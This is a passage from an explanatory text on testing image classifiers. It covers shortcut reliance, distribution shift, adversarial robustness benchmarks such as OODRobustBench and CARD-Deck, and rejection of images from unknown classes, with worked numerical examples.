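Suppose classifier A recognises cows and camels by their shape and is right 85% of the time on every test set. Classifier B looks only at the background, which matches the animal in 95% of the training images. If the background matches in 90% of a new set of photographs, B scores 90% and still beats A, as held-out accuracy predicted. If it matches in only 60%, B scores 60% and the ranking reverses. The ranking reveals B's weakness only when the background matches in fewer than 85% of the photographs.

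Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen and colleagues, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition in simpler terms, which is that the shortcut's link to the label must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

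The 2025 paper argues that a benchmark meant to test robustness to shortcuts is misspecified if its shift doesn't harm the classifiers that use them. On most of the leading datasets the researchers examined, accuracy under shift still rose with held-out accuracy, so by their argument most are misspecified. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube can do well at any hospital whose images come from treated patients, but miss the untreated patients who most need the diagnosis.

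The argument makes a rising line weaker evidence that a network uses no shortcuts, but it doesn't make the line wrong for the images researchers used to measure it. If chest tubes are just as common among patients at the next hospital, the network's average accuracy there may well be high, as the benchmark predicted.

The absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark is a good test for shortcuts. Independent pixel noise weakens the line on CIFAR-10, and Miller explains this by the shape of the data, without reference to a shortcut. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers recommend that people who study robustness to shortcuts prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a developer who chose all test sets this way would overestimate how often held-out accuracy misleads.

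### OODSelect: finding images that reverse the trend

A rising line for a whole test set can hide a large group of images for which the line falls. Suppose classifiers A, B and C have held-out accuracies of 70, 80 and 90%, and get 5, 6 and 7 of ten new images right. Four of those images could still favour the weaker classifiers:

| Images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Four selected images | 3 | 2 | 1 |
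| The other six | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to search for such groups. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure the held-out accuracy of each.
2. Record in a large table whether each model classifies each shifted image correctly.
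3. Fix the number of images to select, S, and give every image a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images as negative as possible, with a penalty if the weights don't add up to S.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that the search did not use.

The method uses adjustable weights because trying every possible subset would take far too long. The researchers run the search on 60% of the models, choose the best settings on another 20%, and compute the final result on the last 20%. They regard a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a clear reversal. The next table gives the largest selection that reached this level in each image dataset. "Pearson" is the ordinary correlation after the probit scaling, and "Spearman" uses only the ranks of the models, so a few extreme models affect it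 less.

| Shifted test set | Pearson, all images | Largest reversed selection | Share of the set | Pearson, selection | Spearman, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
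| Terra Incognita, new wildlife camera | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have a reversed selection that covers more than half of the images. A selection of 50,000 X-rays, or 70% of the set, has a strong negative correlation of −0.83. At hospital 5 and for the sketches, the Pearson correlation is negative but the rank correlation is positive, so the ranking of the models doesn't support a reversal. A few unusual models probably account for the negative Pearson figures. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using ranks leaves their conclusions unchanged, which is true of the X-rays but too strong for these two selections.

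### Could the search create these groups by chance?

Any search through so many images will find patterns in noise. Even if every model answered at random, about half of the images would have a slightly negative correlation with held-out accuracy by chance, and accuracy on thousands of those images together would have a strongly negative one. But this chance pattern wouldn't carry over to new models. For them, the correlation should be close to zero, or positive if better models really do better on those images. The correlations in the table come from models outside the search, so chance differences between models can't explain the result for the X-rays.

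The new models could still resemble the old ones because they share a design. To check this, Salaudeen and colleagues also searched with some families of networks and tested with others, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The strength of the correlations changed, but the reversal on the X-rays remained. Random selections of the same size nearly always kept a clearly positive correlation once they contained a few hundred images.

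However, the researchers searched and tested on the same X-rays instead of holding some out, so they found particular images on which better models do worse but did not show that the next 50,000 X-rays from that hospital would contain a similar group. A stronger test would find a describable group in half of the images and look for the same reversal in the other half. Selections of different sizes did overlap more than they would by chance. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs also made up 68% of the X-ray selection, compared with 61% of the whole set, but that difference is too small for a doctor to identify which patients are at risk.

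Shortcuts are only one possible cause of a reversal. When a label is wrong, a model gets credit for agreeing with the error, so better models can score lower on mislabelled images. The same can happen if two hospitals use different thresholds for "finding" and "no finding". As a control for label errors and general difficulty, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images that most models got wrong. The correlation was usually zero for the hardest few images and −0.44 for 7,500 of the hardest X-rays. The hardest few images are a weak control because almost every model fails on them, which leaves little variation to correlate.

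A strong negative correlation may also involve only a small loss of accuracy. If accuracy on a selection falls steadily from 70.5% for the weakest model to 70.0% for the strongest, the correlation can be close to −1, yet choosing the strongest model lowers accuracy by only half a point. The slope is therefore needed as well to judge how much the choice of model matters. In the conference abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive trend "can be" an artifact of pooling different kinds of images. This fits the evidence better than another version's claim that it "is often" one.

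OODSelect needs up to 4,200 trained models per dataset, so few developers will run it on their own data. The company with the skin-lesion classifier can look for the same problem with far fewer models by fixing its groups before it sees any results, for example by clinic, camera and range of skin tone. With only a handful of candidate networks, it can compare their accuracy on each group directly and doesn't need a correlation. If one candidate leads by two points on the held-out test but trails by six on phone photographs, the company will see the reversal without having searched through thousands of images for it.

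## Whether one robustness test can replace the other

Testing a classifier would take less work if a good score under attack guaranteed a good score under shift, or the reverse. The first guarantee follows from logic alone when a shift changes every image by an amount within the perturbation budget. An attacker could have made the same changes, so accuracy under the shift can't be lower than the true adversarial accuracy. Few real shifts are that small. Making a photograph 10% darker lowers a colour value of 200 by 20 steps, while the usual l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 allows only 8. The guarantee also requires a certified accuracy, because a score under attack can overestimate the true adversarial accuracy. For larger shifts, only experiments can show whether one test can replace the other.

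### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make the case for a link. They argue that any classifier that makes some errors on noisy images should be expected to have adversarial examples too. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat. Suppose someone adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of an image's n numbers. The noisy copy is then about σ√n away from the original, but almost all of that movement runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the answer. The movement towards or away from the boundary has a standard deviation of only σ. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary must be at an l2 distance of

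$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

When σ is 0.1, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, an error rate of 1% means the boundary is 0.23 away from the image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary can therefore cause an error with a far smaller change than random noise typically makes. The gap comes from the large number of pixels. If an image had only three numbers, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the boundary.

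Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula works for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

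The formula also helps explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noise gave almost no protection against attacks. Their noise was no larger than the attack. Ford and colleagues trained with much heavier noise, which improved adversarial robustness, though less than adversarial training did.

A theorem about noisy images holds for a decision boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example above, an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.23 could therefore fool the classifier on at least half of the noisy copies. The theorem doesn't cover the original clean image. Mądry's adversarially trained digit classifier is an exception to the usual pattern, because it resists small changes to clean digits better than an ordinary network does but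 is no more accurate in noise.

Noise is still useful as a quick check on a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, fewer colour levels and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy on noisy images. The test uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't hide the errors. If a defence is supposed to resist small l2 changes but doesn't improve accuracy on noisy images, the tester has good reason to suspect masking and write an adaptive attack.

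Noise can't replace the attack, however. A linear classifier whose boundary is 0.5 away from an image would misclassify only about three in ten million noisy copies at a σ of 0.1, too few to measure. At a σ of 0.2 the error rate would be 0.6%, large enough to measure with a few thousand copies, but for a real network the error rate gives only an approximate distance to the boundary.

Robustness to noise can also be narrow. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The network got 57% right when they added the noise directly, but only 10% on the published files, which contain the same kind of noise after JPEG compression, a difference people can hardly see.

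### Why adversarial training helps with noise and hurts in fog

Both adversarial training and training on noise make networks worse in fog and at low contrast. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies carry fine detail. Random noise has much more of its energy in high frequencies than a natural image does, and blur mostly removes fine detail. Fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies. If training teaches a network to ignore fine detail, it should get better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast.

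To test this, Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. When the researchers confined random noise to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

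The next table shows percent accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severity levels. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that its developers chose to raise held-out accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test also includes them.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
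|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Changed brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Low contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Adversarial training improves average accuracy by four points but makes the mean corruption error worse. The results differ because the mean corruption error divides each error rate by that of a baseline, here the ordinary network. On shot noise, adversarial training cuts the error rate from 32% to 17%, a ratio of 0.53. In fog it raises the error rate from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7. The two changes are about the same size in points, but the change in fog affects the ratio much more. For choosing a classifier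 to use in a foggy harbour, the row for fog is a better guide than either average.

Averaging over severities also hides some of the damage. At the highest severity of low contrast, Ford and colleagues measured 85.7% accuracy for an ordinary network and 55.3% for an adversarially trained one. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually helped on corrupted medical images, but they averaged over the corruptions, so their reported gains may hide losses on some of them.

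Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the content of natural images is in the low ones.

A network can score well on corruptions without being adversarially robust. When the researchers placed a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network, it averaged 83% accuracy on the corruptions, slightly better than with adversarial training. They don't expect such a filter to stop an attacker, who can search for errors in the frequencies it lets through. Adversarial changes can be concentrated in the lower frequencies, as those produced by the PGD attack were against the adversarially trained network.

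### Natural shifts and shortcuts

Robustness to corruptions is also an imperfect guide to accuracy on new photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts, which software creates, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites a later result by Laugros and colleagues, in which synthetic and natural robustness were much more strongly correlated when the synthetic tests covered a broad range of changes. Even so, predicting accuracy at a new site from an attack score requires two uncertain inferences, one from attacks to corruptions and another from corruptions to new photographs.

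Adversarial training can also make a network depend more on shortcuts. Moayeri and colleagues (2022) proved this for a simple model with core features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. In that model, training against l1 or l2 attacks increases reliance on spurious features, but training against l-infinity attacks does so only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones. The researchers also found that twenty adversarially trained image models relied more on backgrounds than ordinary models did. One plausible reason is that a small perturbation can blur the fine detail of an animal's fur but can't turn grass into water. The strong-feature classifier in the toy model has the same weakness.

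Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) show in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that l-infinity perturbations can have the opposite effect. In their simplified two-stage version of adversarial training, they train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb every training example, and then train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They test the second classifier on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The outcome depends on how often the spurious feature matches the label in training and on how easy each feature is to learn.

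In a simplified calculation, the average of a feature times the label roughly measures how useful the feature is in training. This average is 1 for a core feature of strength 1, and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for a spurious feature of strength 1 that matches the label in 75% of the examples. An l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.4 lowers both averages by 0.4.

| Training data | Core feature, before and after | Spurious feature, before and after | Core divided by spurious |
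|---|---|---|---|
| 75% match, equal strength | 1.0 → 0.6 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 2.0 → 6.0 |
| 95% match, core twice as strong | 2.0 → 1.6 | 0.9 → 0.5 | 2.2 → 3.2 |
| 95% match, spurious twice as strong | 1.0 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 1.4 | 0.56 → 0.43 |

In the first two rows, the perturbation removes a larger fraction of the spurious feature's usefulness than of the core feature's, so the second classifier should depend more on the core feature. In the last row, the core feature loses the larger fraction, so the classifier should depend more on the spurious one. This agrees with the main results of Wang, Pan and Wang, who find that l-infinity perturbations help over a wide range of conditions when the correlation is moderate, and still help under an extreme correlation if the core feature is easy to learn.

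They confirmed these results with artificial data, including a version with ordinary step-by-step adversarial training. The evidence from Moayeri's twenty image models is closer to real use, but the theory explains why developers can't assume that adversarial training will strengthen or weaken a particular shortcut. Developers who suspect a shortcut need to test for it directly after adversarial training, even if they already tested the ordinary network.

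### Correlations among fine-tuned models

Many developers fine-tune a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, meaning they train it further on their own, smaller dataset. Two studies of such networks seem to disagree about whether scores for adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift are correlated.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* finds that models that rank high on one test usually rank high on the others. It covers 1,440 combinations of 40 pretrained networks, two forms of adversarial training, three ways of fine-tuning and six small datasets. The researchers tested each combination on unaltered images, on corrupted images and under l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks. With the most thorough way of fine-tuning, the average rank correlation between the five scores was 0.795. It was 0.85 among the large networks and 0.61 among the small ones.

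The average absolute correlation of 0.795 is less relevant to the choice between tests than it looks, because only three of the ten pairs of scores compare an attack with corruptions. Three others compare one attack with another, and four involve unaltered images. The average also ignores the sign of each correlation, so a strong negative one would raise it as much as a strong positive one. Every network in the study had adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The result suggests that a better pretrained network tends to do better on all five scores when all candidates get that training, but it doesn't show what happens when only some do. The study also includes no natural shifts.

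*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly tested 231 models during fine-tuning without adversarial training. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, most fine-tuning methods reached a held-out accuracy of about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under PGD, with a budget of only 1/255, peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. On DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, sketches and clip art, accuracy under shift rose with held-out accuracy and then levelled off. The paper concludes that developers should consider the two forms of robustness separately.

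They measured adversarial accuracy on five datasets and accuracy under shift on a sixth, so their comparison has no model with both scores for the same task. The difference between the two curves still suggests that it is risky to decide when to stop training by looking at held-out or shifted images alone. On Caltech256, by the time the network reached its best held-out accuracy, it had lost more than half of its earlier adversarial accuracy.

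### Attacking shifted images

An attacker doesn't have to wait for clear weather. If a classifier will face both attacks and shifts, the tester can measure them together by taking images from the shifted distribution Q and attacking those:

$$\text{adversarial accuracy under shift} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big(\hat{y}(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta\big).$$

A classifier's accuracy on shifted images under attack can't be calculated from its separate scores for distribution shift and adversarial robustness. One strong CIFAR-10 network has a held-out accuracy of 93.2% and an adversarial accuracy of 70.7%, so it keeps about 76% of its correct answers under attack. Its accuracy on shifted images without an attack is 76.0%. If it kept the same proportion of its correct answers on these images, it would get about 58% of them right under attack. The measured figure is 44.4%, so an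 estimate based on the separate tests would have considerably overstated the network's robustness.

The skin-lesion company could run a small version of the combined test on its phone photographs:

1. Classify 1,000 phone photographs without any attack, and record which answers are correct.
2. Attack each correctly classified photograph with the same budget and the same attack as in the ordinary test, keeping all colour values within their limits.
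3. Divide the number of photographs that are still correct by 1,000, not by the number that were correct at first.
4. Repeat the attack with AutoAttack on a few hundred photographs, if the main run used something faster.

If the classifier gets 760 of 1,000 phone photographs right and the attack fools it on 300 of those 760, its adversarial accuracy under shift is 46%. Dividing the remaining 460 by 760 instead would give 61%, but would leave out the errors caused by the phone. This test covers attacks that edit the image file but not stickers placed on the object.

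The combined test is unnecessary if nobody has a reason to attack the classifier. It also adds nothing if attacks on ordinary images already make the classifier fail completely, as they usually do for networks without adversarial training.

### OODRobustBench

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on 706 networks in *OODRobustBench*. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against l2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet against l-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255. The other 15 were trained against different attacks or against corruptions. The researchers took 187 of the networks from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves.

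The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts, 15 of which are the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Four are natural test sets for ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The last four are for CIFAR-10: two rebuilt test sets, pictures from ImageNet, and drawings and other renditions shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. Each network is tested only on the 19 shifts for its own dataset. With five severities of each corruption, that makes 79 sets of shifted images per network.

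If R is the adversarial accuracy on one such set, the overall score is

$$R_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} R_{c,s}, \qquad R_{\text{nat}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} R_k, \qquad R_{\text{shift}} = \frac{R_{\text{corr}} + R_{\text{nat}}}{2}.$$

Each natural set therefore contributes 12.5% of the score and each corruption 3.3%. A network that averages 40% on the corruptions and 30% on the natural sets scores 35%, whereas a plain average over all 79 sets would give 39.5%. The formula keeps the many corrupted sets from dominating the score, but it also gives ImageNet-A, whose makers selected images that another network misclassified, almost four times the weight of the fog corruption.

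Each network needs 80 attack runs, one for each shifted set and one for the original test images. AutoAttack is too slow for that many runs, so Li, Wang and colleagues use MM5, a version of the minimum-margin attack that is about 32 times as fast. To check that MM5 is strong enough, they compared the two attacks on RobustBench's public models. The resulting adversarial accuracies differed by 0.16 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32. On ten models that they also tested with shifted images, the gap was never more than 0.4 points. Plain PGD was much weaker. For one of the ten models, adversarial accuracy under shift was 40.3% with PGD and 34.7% with AutoAttack.

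A second part of the benchmark uses the original test images but changes the attack. It averages the results of six attacks that most of the networks were not trained against. One uses the usual norm with a larger perturbation budget, and another uses a different norm. Two limit how different the image may look, as measured by a neural network. One alters colours, and one shifts pixels slightly.

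The next table gives the average loss of adversarial accuracy in percentage points, compared with the familiar attack on the original test images.

| Networks | Shifted images | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 27 | 22 |

For the l-infinity networks on CIFAR-10, the largest losses came from the drawings and other renditions (38 points), low contrast (32) and fog (30). Fog and low contrast are also the corruptions on which adversarial training hurt ordinary accuracy.

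Li, Wang and colleagues report that networks with higher adversarial accuracy lose more of it under shift, which they see as a sign of diminishing returns. The loss is larger in percentage points, but not always as a share of the original score. The network in the earlier example falls from 70.7% to 44.4%, losing 26 points, or 37% of its score. One of the weakest networks on their list falls from 43.3% to 25.3%, losing only 18 points but 42% of its score. The stronger network still has much higher adversarial accuracy on shifted images.

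### Large changes in rank

Two CIFAR-10 networks moved a long way in the ranking when the researchers added shifted images and unseen attacks to the test. A network trained with a method called HAT fell from 22nd to 57th, while one trained with hypersphere embedding rose from 70th to third. The final ranking uses the average of the two parts of the benchmark, so the separate scores, in percent, are more informative:

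| Method | Familiar attack, original images | Familiar attack, shifted images | Unseen attacks, original images | Average of the last two | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 | 32.6 | 22 → 57 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 | 39.3 | 70 → 3 |

Hypersphere embedding rises in the final ranking only because of its results on unseen attacks. It does worse than HAT on shifted images, so a developer worried about new cameras would make the wrong choice by following that ranking.

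HAT's problem with shifted images is mainly with random noise. Its adversarial accuracy falls by 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, while the average network loses between 8 and 12. These extra losses lower its overall score on shifted images by only about three points, because the three kinds of noise make up a tenth of that score. The overall score therefore greatly understates the problem for a classifier whose camera will work in dim light, where images are noisy.

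For most dataset shifts, adversarial accuracy on the original images predicts adversarial accuracy on the shifted ones well, with an R² above 0.9. The fit is weaker for noise, fog, low contrast and drawings. It also gets worse when the weaker networks are left out, so the prediction is less reliable among the strong candidates that a developer would seriously consider. How well adversarial accuracy predicts robustness to unseen attacks depends on the attack. Accuracy under one norm predicts accuracy under another fairly well, but on CIFAR-10 it has almost no relation to accuracy under attacks that move pixels out of place.

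Held-out accuracy is no substitute for testing adversarial accuracy under distribution shift. Li, Wang and colleagues found no clear relation between the two on CIFAR-10 and a weak one on ImageNet. One CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% held-out accuracy classifies 39.6% of the shifted images correctly under attack, while another with 88.7% held-out accuracy classifies 42.7% correctly.

### CARD-Deck: accurate under shift, helpless under attack

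CARD-Deck provides the clearest evidence that a shift test can't replace an attack test. It is a method based on compressed networks, and it ranked first on RobustBench's leaderboard for corruptions. PLAT is another leading method from that leaderboard. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 for the attacks.

| Network | Held-out | Under shift | Under attack | Under shift and attack |
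|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Highest adversarial accuracy | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 |

CARD-Deck scores 19 points higher under distribution shift than the network with standard adversarial training, but it is almost useless under attack. That weakness hardly matters for sorting holiday photographs, but it makes CARD-Deck a poor choice for filtering prohibited images, because people would have a reason to alter them.

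The last row shows that a network can do well on both tests. Adaptive smoothing, which combines two networks, is less than five points behind CARD-Deck under shift and more than 68 points ahead under attack. But simply combining methods for the two problems may not work. Li, Wang and colleagues tested one such combination, which trains on several attacks and treats each as a separate source of data. It scored 26.2% under shift and attack, four points lower than standard adversarial training.

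### How far the trend can go

If adversarial accuracy under shift rises in a straight line with adversarial accuracy on the original images, the line can be extended to a perfect network. Li, Wang and colleagues did this for networks built with existing methods and got a ceiling for each setting:

$$\text{ceiling} = \text{slope}\times 100 + \text{intercept}.$$

On shifted images, the ceilings are 66% for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks, 71% under l2 attacks, and 43% for ImageNet. Some single shifts are much worse. On ImageNet, raising adversarial accuracy on clear images by ten points raises it by only about one point in fog.

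The ceilings depend heavily on the assumption that the line stays straight. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 70.7% adversarial accuracy on the original images, so almost 30 points of the line are extrapolated. The researchers also fitted the line to plain percentages. *Accuracy on the Line* first rescales accuracy with the probit, and on that scale a rising straight line has no ceiling below 100%.

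The choice of scale changes the forecast in a rough check using the strongest and weakest networks mentioned above, at 70.7% and 43.3%. In plain percentages, a line through the two gives 58% adversarial accuracy under shift when adversarial accuracy on the original images is 90%, and 65% when it is 100%. On the probit scale, a line through them gives 66% at 90% and 88% at 99%. Since adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 may level off near 90% anyway, around 60% is a more useful forecast than the official ceiling. Either way, existing methods would leave a large share of shifted images open to attack.

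A new method could also score above the line, as some already do for unseen attacks, where hypersphere embedding scores 16 points more than the line predicts and adaptive smoothing nine points more. On shifted images, none of the specialised defences that Li, Wang and colleagues tested was more than about three points above the line, and the largest gain came from a network with an adversarial accuracy of only 3.4% under shift. RobustBench uses attacks on the original test images only, so a newer network's rank there can't show whether it has exceeded the ceiling unless the network is also attacked on the shifted images.

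## Testing the response to images of unknown classes

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, but in use it will receive images that fit none of them. A nurse might photograph a tattoo with the skin-lesion classifier by mistake, or a piece of plastic might pass under the camera of a food-sorting machine. The developer can't include every such object in the training set because nobody can predict them all. Every class is wrong for such an image, so the tester measures whether the classifier rejects it (declines to assign a class) instead of measuring accuracy. A person can then review the rejected image, or the user can take another photograph.

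### Rejection by maximum softmax probability

The usual starting point works with any trained network. The softmax function turns the network's class scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_c\, p_c .$$

The largest of these numbers is the maximum softmax probability. The classifier rejects an image if this confidence is below a chosen threshold.

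A network can be as confident about an unfamiliar object as about a familiar one, because softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between class scores. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 for three classes give a confidence of 93.6%, and so do the much weaker scores 2, −1 and −2, which an unfamiliar object might get. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, which belong to none of its classes, and 80% on the test images it got wrong.

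These percentages therefore don't reliably show how likely an answer is to be right, but they are still usually higher for images of known classes. When a CIFAR-10 test image and a scene photograph were picked at random, the test image had the higher confidence about 95% of the time. Most later methods still use a threshold but apply it to a different score. Some use the highest class score before softmax, while others measure how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images.

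### What the usual metrics leave out

The 95% in that comparison is an AUROC of 0.95, the same measure as the AUC of a medical classifier, here applied to telling known images from unknown ones. It summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system must use a single threshold.

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) fixes a threshold, but researchers define it in two opposite ways. If known images count as positive, an FPR95 of 40% means that a threshold accepting 95% of known images also accepts 40% of unknown ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for rejection, counts unknown images as positive. An FPR95 of 40% then means that a threshold rejecting 95% of unknown images also rejects 40% of known ones. A report should state which definition it uses.

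Neither metric depends on how common unknown images are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images in a clinic show unknown objects, and the threshold accepts 95% of known images and rejects 80% of unknown ones. The classifier rejects 80 unknown images and 495 known ones, so only 14% of the rejected images are unknown. Staff who check the rejected images may soon stop taking the rejections seriously.

Spratling's more basic objection is that both metrics ignore which class the classifier assigns to the images it accepts. A classifier that separated known from unknown images perfectly, then labelled the known ones at random, would get a perfect AUROC. He also objects that researchers often set a new threshold for each unknown dataset, and sometimes tune the rejection method on it too. This isn't possible for a deployed classifier, because the source of its next image is unknown.

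### Spratling's benchmark

Spratling tests each classifier on five types of data with a single threshold. For a CIFAR-10 classifier they are:

- **Clean:** the ordinary test images.
- **Corrupt:** the same images with artificial noise, blur, fog and similar defects.
- **Adversarial:** test images altered by AutoAttack, once with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and once with an l2 budget of 0.5.
- **Novel:** textures, house numbers and the objects in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes.
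- **Unrecognisable:** random blobs, random pixel values, test images with their pixels shuffled, and test images with their wave patterns shifted at random.

The tester finds the clean images that the classifier labels correctly and sets the threshold so that it accepts 95% of them. The same threshold then applies to all five types. The score, adapted from an error rate proposed by Zhu and colleagues, is the detection accuracy rate (DAR):

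$$\text{DAR} = \frac{\text{correct answers accepted} + \text{wrong answers rejected}}{\text{all images}} .$$

On unknown images every answer is wrong, so the DAR is simply the share that the classifier rejects.

Suppose a classifier would label 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. It accepts 855 of these (95%) and rejects 40 of the 100 images it would get wrong. Its DAR on clean images is (855 + 40)/1,000, or 89.5%. If it rejects 300 of 1,000 images of unknown classes, its DAR on those is 30%.

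The DAR counts it as a success when the classifier rejects an image it would have misclassified, which suits a system with a person ready to take over. But a classifier that would misclassify every foggy image and rejects them all scores 100% in fog, even though it is useless there. For known classes, the tester should therefore also record the share of images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, which is 85.5% in the example.

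### Where classifiers did worst

Spratling trained small networks in several ways and tested 16 leading networks from RobustBench. The table gives the DAR in percent for a selection of these networks. PixMix is a training method that blends images with complex patterns such as fractals.

| Network | Clean | Corrupt | Adversarial | Novel | Unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 |
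| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10, RobustBench, l2 | 93.5 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, RobustBench, l-infinity | 92.1 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 60.1 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, RobustBench, l-infinity | 79.8 | 79.3 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 99.0 |

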